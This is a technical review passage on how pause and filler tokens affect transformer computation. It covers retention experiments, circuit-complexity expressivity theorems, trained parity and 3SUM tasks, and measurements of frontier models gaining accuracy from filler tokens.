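$$x_{t+1}=(a_t x_t+b_t)\bmod 37$$

The model learned one task, a fixed list of pairs $(a_t,b_t)$, then trained on a second, either normally or with a masked pause after every number. Both versions fitted the second task almost perfectly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁷. On the first task, the loss was then about 6 nats without pauses and 1.5 nats with them. When the researchers repeated this stage as the start of a longer experiment, the gap was smaller, with a loss of 5.8 nats without pauses and 2.7 nats with them.

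This is weaker evidence for retention than it appears, because the researchers tested the two tasks in different formats. They tested the model trained with pauses on the new task with pauses in the input, and on the old task without them. The tasks also conflict, because the same first number usually requires a different second number in each, and nothing in a plain sequence shows which task it belongs to. A model that has learned the new task on plain sequences must get that step of the old task wrong. A model trained with pauses can avoid the conflict by applying the new rule when it sees pauses and the old rule otherwise.

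The results don't include the new-task loss without pauses. If that loss is high, the model has kept the old task only by making the new one depend on pauses that won't be there at inference. The retention was also short-lived. After two more tasks, the loss on the first one was 6.0 nats with pauses and 8.8 without, both worse than the 3.6 from guessing evenly among the 37 numbers.

A second pilot examined what the model stores at the end of a step. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 synthetic math problems in which every step has an integer answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a single hidden state, to recover these integers from the period that ends each step. The table shows how often it succeeded, in percent:

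| Training | Current step's answer | Next step's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.3 | 6.2 |
| Boundary pauses, masked | 28.2 | 10.4 |
| Boundary pauses, not masked | 27.0 | 9.4 |

When a pause follows a period, the model doesn't have to predict the next word at the period, which seems to leave room there for information about the solution. This resembles the separation of state and prediction that Monea and colleagues tested in pretraining. However, the effect is almost as strong without masking, so it can't explain why masking would improve accuracy.

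### When the retention theorem holds

The paper also gives a theorem about plain inputs from the old task. An input's margin is the gap between the two highest output scores before the softmax. If fine-tuning changes every score by at most $\delta$, the highest can fall by $\delta$ while another rises by $\delta$, so any prediction with a margin above $2\delta$ stays the same.

Suppose the bound on this change is $\delta_O$ for ordinary fine-tuning. With masked pauses, it is $\beta\delta_O$, where

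$$\beta=\kappa\left(\lambda+\frac{\nu}{I_O}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the amount of updating that pause training needs to fit the new task, relative to ordinary training. The factor $\lambda$ limits how much of the ordinary interference with the old task carries over to the pause positions. The last term is $\nu$, any new interference from the pauses, divided by $I_O$, the ordinary interference.

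Masked pauses give the stronger guarantee only if $\beta<1$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\nu/I_O=0.1$, for example, this condition holds when pause training needs 1.2 times as much updating ($\beta=0.72$) but fails when it needs twice as much ($\beta=1.2$). The researchers don't measure $\beta$ in any model. The theorem also assumes that the weights change little enough for the scores to respond linearly. Because it compares worst-case guarantees, the method with the weaker guarantee could still retain more in practice.

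### Retention in real models

If masked pauses protect what a model already knows, fine-tuning on math should do less damage to its other abilities. The paper's main evidence is an average over MMLU, GPQA, HellaSwag, BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks) and PhysicalIQA for Qwen3-1.7B. The full results show no such advantage in the four other models below:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary math training | After math training with boundary pauses |
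|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.5 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.9 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 49.8 | 49.5 |

The two Llama models are the best test of retention because ordinary training made them worse, and boundary pauses didn't prevent that. Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than before training, which retention alone can't explain. Pauses didn't have to be at boundaries in that model either, since random pauses gave 49.9. After training on code, random and low-likelihood pauses gave 49.7 and 50.0, compared with 48.9 for boundary pauses and 44.1 for ordinary training.

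Individual answers also suggest that retention accounts for only a minor part of the accuracy gain from boundary pauses. Of the GSM8K and MATH questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered correctly before training, it still got 89.2% right after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.0% after fine-tuning with boundary pauses. Of the questions it had missed, it solved 38.2% and 41.1%, respectively. Newly solved questions therefore account for about three-quarters of the gain from boundary pauses.

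There is better evidence that boundary pauses have a local effect. Fine-tuning lowers the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, making them less varied. On GSM8K, entropy at step boundaries fell from 0.50 to 0.28 with ordinary training but only to 0.37 with boundary pauses. Averaged over all tokens, entropy was almost identical for the two methods.

Masking may reduce forgetting even without pauses. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set of science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on four other tests by an average of 6.6 points. Masking tokens during training cut this drop to 1.5 points and also gave higher accuracy on the target task. A useful control for Masked Boundary Pause would be to leave the first token of each step out of the loss without inserting a pause.

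Jaehyeon Kim and colleagues also tried boundary pauses in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to each problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. The model sampled its answers without pauses, and the researchers added them only when computing the update. Rewards rose faster with pauses in both models tested. Early in training, more groups contained both right and wrong answers, a mix GRPO needs to learn from correctness. The researchers attribute this to retained diversity, but faster learning could also have turned all-wrong groups into mixed ones.

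Average final accuracy on GSM8K, MATH, AMC23 and Minerva was 1.3 points higher than with standard GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Without AMC23, Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.9 points, but Qwen3-4B did 2.0 points worse because its Minerva score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

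## What can extra positions compute in principle?

In most of the experiments so far, it's hard to tell whether a gain came from computation at the added positions or from better weights. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by studying what a transformer can compute with and without added positions. Some simplified transformers can provably compute more with them. With enough blank tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute everything that a large class of shallow circuits can. But small models have needed detailed supervision to learn to use these tokens.

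### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit passes input bits through gates, each of which outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth corresponds to running time on a parallel computer. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is similar. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe circuit complexity as the branch of theory that has proved best suited to analyzing transformers, in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

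Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for every input length $n$. The main classes differ in how depth grows with $n$ and in which gates they allow:

| Class | Gates | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT | Constant | Polynomial in $n$ |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus threshold gates | Constant | Polynomial in $n$ |
| NC | AND, OR, NOT | At most a fixed power of $\log n$ | Polynomial in $n$ |
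| P | All problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | No separate limit | Polynomial in $n$ |

Each class contains the ones above it. AND and OR gates in AC⁰ can have any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.

Parity, whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, shows why counting matters. A circuit can compute it with two levels of threshold gates. The first level has $n$ gates, and gate $k$ checks whether the input has at least $k$ ones. For the input 1011, these gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0. The final gate adds the outputs with alternating signs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and a result of 1 means the count is odd. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity, so AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰.

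### More computations than input tokens

The theorem from Goyal and colleagues doesn't use circuits. It covers tasks in which the model has to combine $N$ pairs of input tokens independently and then aggregate the results:

$$f(v_1,\dots,v_n)=g\big(v_{i_1}\circ v_{j_1},\;\dots,\;v_{i_N}\circ v_{j_N}\big)$$

Here $\circ$ is any operation on two tokens, such as addition or a comparison, and $g$ aggregates the results. Informally, if $N$ is larger than the number of input tokens $n$, a two-layer transformer can do the task only with pause tokens, and $N-n$ of them are enough. The attention module also needs enough parameters to select a different pair at each position.

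Suppose a question comes with five pieces of evidence and four possible answers, each represented by one token. Comparing every answer with every piece of evidence takes 20 operations, but the input has only nine positions, so the model would need 11 pause tokens to give each operation its own position.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume each position can carry out only one operation per layer and store only one token's worth of information. A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers and could probably hold several results. By their account, selecting a pair takes two attention heads, so a layer with 32 heads might select 16 pairs at each position. The theorem shows how having too few positions could limit a model, but not that real models reach this limit.

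### Pauses as wires and gates

London and Kanade analyze transformers with a fixed number of layers and a hidden size that grows with $\log n$. They first assume constant precision, meaning that the number of bits per value does not depend on the input's length. With a polynomial number of pauses, such transformers compute exactly the functions in AC⁰.

London and Kanade show that transformers with pause tokens can compute all of AC⁰ by converting a circuit into a transformer. They append one pause for each wire in the circuit and one for each gate. The position encodings store the circuit diagram, which specifies the input or gate each wire position reads from. Two transformer layers compute each level of the circuit. In the first, each wire position attends to its source and copies the bit. In the second, each gate position attends to its incoming wires and averages their bits, and the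 feedforward network turns the average into a 0 or 1.

Take the circuit ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND $x_3$ with inputs 1, 0 and 1. It has four wires and two gates, so the transformer gets six pauses. The circuit has two levels, so the transformer needs four layers:

| Layer | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two wires into the OR gate copy $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | The OR gate averages its wires and outputs 1 if the average is above 0 | 1 |
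| 3 | The two wires into the AND gate copy the OR gate's output and $x_3$, then flip both bits | 0 and 0 |
| 4 | The AND gate averages its wires and outputs 1 if the average is exactly 0 | 1 |

The causal mask causes no trouble if every gate comes after the wires that feed it.

Precision determines which gates are possible. With a constant number of bits, a gate position can detect whether any of its wires carries a 1, which is enough for OR and AND, but it can't count the 1s as the number of wires grows. If the number of bits grows with $\log n$, the average is precise enough to compare with a threshold, and the same construction gives all of TC⁰. Transformers of this kind can't go beyond TC⁰, even with a polynomial number of pauses.

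Without pauses, constant-precision transformers compute strictly less than AC⁰. They have only $n$ positions, so a circuit with about $n^k$ gates can simulate any of them, where $k$ is fixed. AC⁰ contains functions that need more gates than that, whatever $k$ is. Pauses remove this limit because the number of pauses can grow as any power of $n$.

In this proof, the weights and position encodings can be different for each input length, with no limit on how hard they are to find. Such "non-uniform" models are unrealistically powerful and can even solve some undecidable problems, because the answer for each length can be built in. A uniform family is more realistic, because one simple program must generate the model for every length.

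For uniform families, the result is much weaker. London and Kanade can separate transformers with pauses from those without only when both have the same fixed number of layers, and the model with pauses may need a quasi-polynomial number of pauses, $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $c=2$, that is nearly 10³⁰ pauses, compared with a million if the number of pauses were $n^2$.

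They also have no proof that pauses add anything at logarithmic precision, uniform or not. Logarithmic precision is the more relevant case for most models, since a 32-bit number has more than $\log_2 n$ bits at any practical input length. Aggressive quantization, which stores numbers in very few bits, brings a model closer to the constant-precision case. But if only the weights are quantized and the activations stay precise, the model can still reach TC⁰ if its feedforward layers can apply thresholds exactly.

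London and Kanade prove that pauses can't make up for missing layers in constant-precision transformers. For any fixed number of layers, some deeper transformer can compute functions that no transformer with that many layers can, even when both have polynomially many pauses.

### One token for every combination

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that padded transformers with logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, but their construction is based on logic and uses the same weights for every input length. They describe each problem with a formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. With $k$ variables and $n$ positions, there are $n^k$ ways to assign positions to variables. The transformer gets one padding token for each assignment and evaluates the formula for all assignments in parallel.

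Consider the four-symbol string 1010 and the claim that every 1 has a 0 somewhere after it. The claim needs two variables: $i$ for the position of a 1 and $j$ for the position of a later 0. This takes $4^2=16$ padding tokens, one for each pair $(i,j)$. Each token works out its own $i$ and $j$ from its place in the sequence, looks up the symbols there, and checks whether $j$ comes after $i$ and holds a 0:

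| | $j=1$ | $j=2$ | $j=3$ | $j=4$ | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i=1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 |
| $i=2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| $i=3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| $i=4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each token then attends to the four tokens in its row and averages their results. If the average is above 1/8, at least one entry is true, so position $i$ has a 0 after it. The average is above 1/8 in the first three rows but not in the fourth. Position 4 still satisfies the claim because it holds a 0. A second round of attention averages over $i$. All four positions satisfy the claim, so the average is 1. This is above the 7/8 cutoff for "every", so the claim is true.

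To reach all of TC⁰, the transformer must also evaluate whether something holds for most pairs of positions. It does this in the same way, by comparing an average with 1/2.

A polynomial number of tokens can still be very large. An input of 1,000 tokens needs a million padding tokens for two variables and a billion for three. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of a billion tokens would take up 131 TB.

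These theorems need so many tokens partly because TC⁰ includes circuits of any polynomial size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that a model without padding does computation bounded by a fixed power of $n$, so it is hard to match with an entire circuit class. The paper also shows that hybrid models, which use attention in only some layers, capture all of NC¹ when given polynomial padding. NC¹ is the part of NC with depth proportional to $\log n$, and theorists believe it is larger than TC⁰.

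### What looping adds

To find out whether two nodes in a network are connected, a model may have to follow a long path. Theorists believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for networks of every size, even with padding. Running the layers in a loop solves the problem. One method stores each triple of nodes $(a,b,c)$ in its own padding token. If $a$ reaches $b$ and $b$ reaches $c$, the model records that $a$ reaches $c$. Each pass through the loop doubles the length of the paths covered, so ten passes are enough for paths of up to 1,024 steps.

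Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers that repeat a block of layers about $(\log n)^d$ times, with polynomial padding, can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the version of TC⁰ whose depth can grow as $(\log n)^d$. Together, the TCᵈ classes make up NC, the set of problems that fast parallel computation can solve. Galashov and colleagues note that a model can't run these repeated passes in parallel the way it processes pause tokens, so looping adds time.

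A construction by Saunshi and colleagues reproduces $m$ steps of chain of thought in $m$ loops, but it also uses $m$ additional positions, a larger hidden size and more attention heads, so the result depends on more than looping. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) discuss the construction in their survey *Looped Transformers* and suggest varying the loops and the positions independently. Experiments with memory tokens in looped models, discussed in a later section, are also relevant to separating the effects of loops and positions.

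The theorems above make different assumptions about the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, use "hard" attention, which attends only to the positions with the highest score, whereas London and Kanade use the ordinary softmax. In May 2026, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked out which of these choices matter when padding is polynomial. Only precision and depth have a large effect:

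| Depth | Constant precision | Logarithmic or higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | AC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| Block repeated about $(\log n)^d$ times | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

These results don't depend on the type of attention, and they depend little on how uniform the models are. Hidden size doesn't matter either, as long as each hidden state has enough bits to give every position its own address. Addressing 128,000 positions takes only 17 bits, and a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536. Even a polynomially large hidden size can't make up for constant precision, and precision beyond $\log n$ bits adds no computational power.

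So the equivalences don't depend on an unusual choice of attention or hidden size. However, the proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, and Svete and colleagues warn that the results, particularly the upper limits, may not hold for the floating-point numbers that most models use. They also leave open whether padding is necessary, but conjecture that realistic transformers without it can't compute all of AC⁰ or TC⁰ unless larger circuits in these classes are no more powerful than smaller ones.

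### Chain of thought goes further

London and Kanade cite earlier proofs that a transformer can compute everything in P if it writes out a polynomial number of reasoning steps. Such a model can easily compute parity, for example, by reading one bit at a time and writing down whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each step only has to combine the previous answer with the next bit.

At constant precision, chain of thought is provably more powerful than padding, because padding gives only AC⁰, and parity is in P but outside AC⁰. At logarithmic precision, the same claim depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller even than the class of circuits with logarithmic depth, but nobody had proved this when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* appeared in January 2026. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary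 Inputs* (June 2026), proving that some explicit function needs TC⁰ circuits of more than polynomial size was still a central open problem.

Limits on circuits are hard to prove. For general circuits with two-input gates, the best lower bound for an explicit function was about $3.5n$ gates as of October 2026, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), although a random function almost always needs exponentially many. But the conjectured gap between TC⁰ and P may soon be settled. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had treated this problem as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

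### Learning parity

London and Kanade also tested whether training can find such a computation. They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits, using half a million training examples for each length. One model had a causal mask and answered immediately, another had no mask and answered immediately, and a third had a causal mask and as many pauses as there were bits.

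When the loss applied only to the final answer, no model did better than chance at any length. Parity is hard for gradient descent, partly because getting most of the bits right doesn't bring the model any closer to the answer. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites a lower bound on the order of $n^k$ examples for the related problem of learning the parity of an unknown set of $k$ bits out of $n$. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) notes that the usual remedy is to train the model on intermediate steps.

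London and Kanade therefore added hints to the training. At the $j$-th pause, the model had to predict whether the input contained at least $j$ ones, which is what the first level of the parity circuit computes. With these hints, the model with pauses performed best. The model without a mask was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, while the causal model without pauses had dropped to chance accuracy by 100 bits.

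The causal model without pauses was at a disadvantage because it got different hints. Only its last position can attend to the whole input, so London and Kanade trained each position to predict the parity of the bits up to that point. For later positions, this is nearly as hard as the original problem. The unmasked model is a fairer comparison because it got the same hints as the model with pauses. It did well up to 200 bits without any extra positions, so much of the benefit of pauses probably comes from having more positions that can attend to the whole input.

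### Learning 3SUM with filler tokens

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a task called 3SUM, in which the model has to decide whether any three of its inputs add up to zero when each digit is added separately and carries are ignored. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both digits, which counts as 0 when the carry is ignored.

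Filler tokens allow a parallel solution. In one layer, each dot adds up a different pair of inputs:

| Pair | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 74 | 28 | 83 | 37 | 90 |

In the next layer, each dot attends to a third input that would bring its sum to zero, if one exists. For the CD dot, that input is B, whose value is 10. The last position then only has to check whether any dot has a match. With 12 inputs, the general construction from Merrill and Sabharwal would use $n^3$ tokens for three variables, or 1,728, but this method needs only one per pair, or 66.

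Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, from scratch on 10 million examples. With 12 inputs of three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy with filler tokens but 66% without them, which they describe as near random, even though the version without filler tokens made five times as many passes through the data. With six inputs, the model could learn the task with or without filler tokens.

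The trained model used the dots. In a version with 14 inputs and 184 dots, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Fourteen inputs form 91 pairs, about half the number of dots, so it makes sense that about half the dots contained most of the information the model needed.

Learning this required training data in which half of the examples had a written chain of thought in place of the dots. The chain listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Such a chain suits filler tokens because no sum depends on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs with 14 inputs, no better than without filler.

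Training on a more natural chain of thought didn't work either. This chain checked one digit of a triple and moved on to the next only if the first sum was zero, so later steps depended on earlier results. In eight of nine runs, the model transferred nothing useful from these examples to filler tokens. The ninth model scored well, but it still got 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

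A second task shows that added positions can also help because they come after the whole input. The model had to count pairs of inputs that add up to zero, but each digit was shifted by a hidden offset, and only the last input token revealed which of ten sets of offsets applied. Under a causal mask, only computation at that token and at the filler tokens after it could use the offsets. The best of five runs scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with chain of thought. A document followed by a question has the same structure, so pauses may help more often for this reason than because a task needs many parallel computations.

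The model that failed on 3SUM without filler may still have been able to compute the answer. Pfau and colleagues mention a rough estimate that a transformer with only 10 million parameters might have the capacity to handle up to 10,000 inputs without filler, though they consider this unrealistic because it ignores the difficulty of learning. If the true capacity is anywhere near that estimate, the model failed at 12 inputs because training didn't find a solution, and filler tokens helped by making one easier to learn.

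### Why the theorems don't predict gains

An expressivity theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never find them. In London and Kanade's construction, the position encodings contain a circuit for one problem. A language model has to use the same weights and position encodings for every task, and its training data rarely describe a circuit. London and Kanade point out that written reasoning usually consists of sequential steps, and supervision of this kind failed to transfer in the 3SUM experiment.

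The theorems also describe how computing power grows as inputs get longer, so they don't imply that ten pauses will help with a 100-token question. The model may already have enough positions, or may need more layers instead.

The upper limits are more informative about trained models, because training can't produce a function that no weights can compute. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, pause training can't make a fixed-depth transformer solve every problem in P at all input lengths. The transformer could still solve short instances, since the limits apply only as inputs grow.

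Detailed supervision, such as the hints for parity or the pair sums for 3SUM, may also not always be necessary. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that some large pretrained models answer better with filler tokens without any such training.

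## Can large models compute over filler tokens they were never trained to use?

Evidence from hidden states suggests that some large models can compute over filler tokens, at least on certain tasks. As far as outsiders know, nobody trained these models to use filler such as a row of dots or a count to 100. Filler is therefore a cleaner test of extra positions than trained pause tokens, because the model has the same weights with and without it. Any benefit must come from the tokens' presence in the input. The model might use the extra positions to work on the question, or the filler might only change how it processes the other tokens.

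Most models tested in 2023 did not seem to benefit from filler tokens they had not been trained to use. *Reading Between the Dots* recounts that Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with rows of periods. In other tests that year, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also showed no benefit. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K but little or nothing on three simpler math tasks.

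### Gains in newer models

Two years later, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found consistent gains in several newer models. Well-known math problems were unsuitable for this test because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of them without any written reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorized the answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 mostly easy competition problems from less widely known sources and generated 3,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each. The prompt contained ten solved examples, the problem and a count such as "1 2 3 … 300", and the model had to answer immediately.

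Filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%, or about 53 more problems solved. If filler had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than once in a million tries. Repeating the problem five times instead of adding filler worked equally well. The table shows accuracy in percent for a selection of models:

| Model | Competition: plain | Counting to 300 | Problem five times | Arithmetic: plain | Counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
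|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The effect appears in models at least as early as Claude 3 Opus, which gained 2.7 points from repeating the problem. Repeating the problem may help more than filler in some models because of the causal mask. The model processes the first words of a problem without access to the last ones, but every word in a second copy can attend to the whole problem.

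Most of the benefit came from the first few dozen tokens. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without filler, 56.5% after a count to 30, 58.7% after a count to 100 and 55.5% after a count to 1,000. The choice of symbols made little difference for Opus 4.5, which scored 50% on the competition problems with dots and 51% with meaningless Latin text. But counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, whereas repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

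The standard prompt said that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem". This explanation might have helped by itself, so Greenblatt varied the wording. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the standard prompt, 50.4% without the explanation, and 51.1% with the filler labeled "distractor tokens". It scored 45.8%, about the same as the baseline, when the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, so the tokens themselves caused the improvement.

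These problems involve a lot of calculation, but Greenblatt's later work on chains of facts suggests that filler helps with more than arithmetic. A two-fact question in this style asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death, and harder questions link three facts. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%.

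### Differences between models and tasks

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models using a count to 100 as filler. With the filler, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on the multiplication task and nothing on the arithmetic problems. GLM-5 had no significant gain on either task. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% and 98.5% without filler, so these tasks are now too easy to show much about the strongest models.

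One of the largest apparent gains is probably mostly an artifact. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, but the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of the filler attempts, despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those attempts, which probably left mainly easy problems. They measured the effect of this selection in Opus 4.5. With filler, that model wrote out its reasoning in 61% of attempts and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers prevented written reasoning by starting the answer for it, it scored 57.0%.

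Filler can also change the form of the output. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples and no filler. Adding a list of animal names lowered its score to zero because the model wrote long texts instead of a number, while adding Fibonacci numbers raised the score 1.5 points above the no-filler result. A large change in score from one type of filler therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filler affected the calculation.

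For smaller models, the evidence is mixed. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added spaces, periods, line breaks and other symbols to multiple-choice questions, without giving any solved examples. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and report that the smallest gained most, by up to 12.4 points. That figure is the best result among many symbols and lengths. The table shows accuracy in percent with spaces on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions:

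| Model | MMLU, no filler | MMLU, 64 spaces | ARC, no filler | ARC, 64 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.0 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 67.0 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7 | 78.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 95.1 |

Jang and colleagues suggest that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. But the 4-billion-parameter model did worse with spaces, and in Greenblatt's tests the weaker models gained least. Another possibility is that SmolLM2 favors certain answer letters and filler weakens this bias. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, so weakening the bias could raise the score without any additional computation on the question.

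They also tested OLMo-2-13B at checkpoints throughout its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score. The line breaks began to help slightly in the last 5–10% of pretraining, and they raised the score by about one point at every checkpoint during instruction tuning. Ordinary training can apparently teach a model to benefit from filler, or at least to tolerate it. But very long filler was still harmful: with 8,192 spaces, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fell to about chance on MMLU.

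### Gains without work on the question

Filler tokens can improve accuracy even when they can't attend to the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a long row of slashes before the question, where the causal mask prevents the slashes from attending to it. Accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over five runs, rose in all six models they tested, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

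They explain this as a side effect of attention. The weights in a softmax must sum to 1, so each slash takes a little weight from the other tokens. All slashes contribute nearly the same value, which changes the attention output $a$ at a later position to roughly

$$a'=\lambda a+b$$

where $\lambda$ is a little below 1 and $b$ is the slashes' combined contribution. In the feedforward network of the first layer, this leaves fewer activations near zero. Shi and colleagues then changed the activations directly, without adding any tokens, and report similar improvements. This makes it plausible that the slashes help by shifting activations, although it's less clear why the shift should help with reasoning.

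The larger gains usually need filler after the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Putting the filler before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points, about the size of the measurement error. A general shift in activations would presumably have helped in both places.

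Even filler placed after the question can raise accuracy without the model processing the question at the filler positions. In Qwen3-235B, with no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, such as the greater distance between the question and the answer. Researchers have to look at a model's hidden states to find out whether it computes on the question at the filler positions.

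### Four tasks with known intermediate values

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks did this in *Reading Between the Dots*. They used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion), and four tasks in which the model has to find at least one intermediate value before it can answer. The prompts included five solved examples with filler. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with one of the better amounts of filler:

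| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

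The equations also included irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 got an easier version. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points here but at most about two on Greenblatt's problems, which shows how much the effect depends on the task. The gain on sums of two facts was small because larger changes in both directions partly cancelled out. Of 1,500 answers, counting changed 135 from wrong to right, so it must also have changed dozens from right to wrong.

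Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on the first task, but scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse. With more filler, accuracy rose, then leveled off and eventually declined. Filler before the question didn't help. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition, so size alone isn't enough for a model to benefit much from filler.

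Kimi K2.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 46%. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. In the 71% of attempts that followed the required format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25.

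### Attention from question to filler to answer

The attention weights show a route that information could take through the filler. In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. Its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40, when there is no filler. Adding filler reduces this to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13% with 10 dots or 18% with 100.

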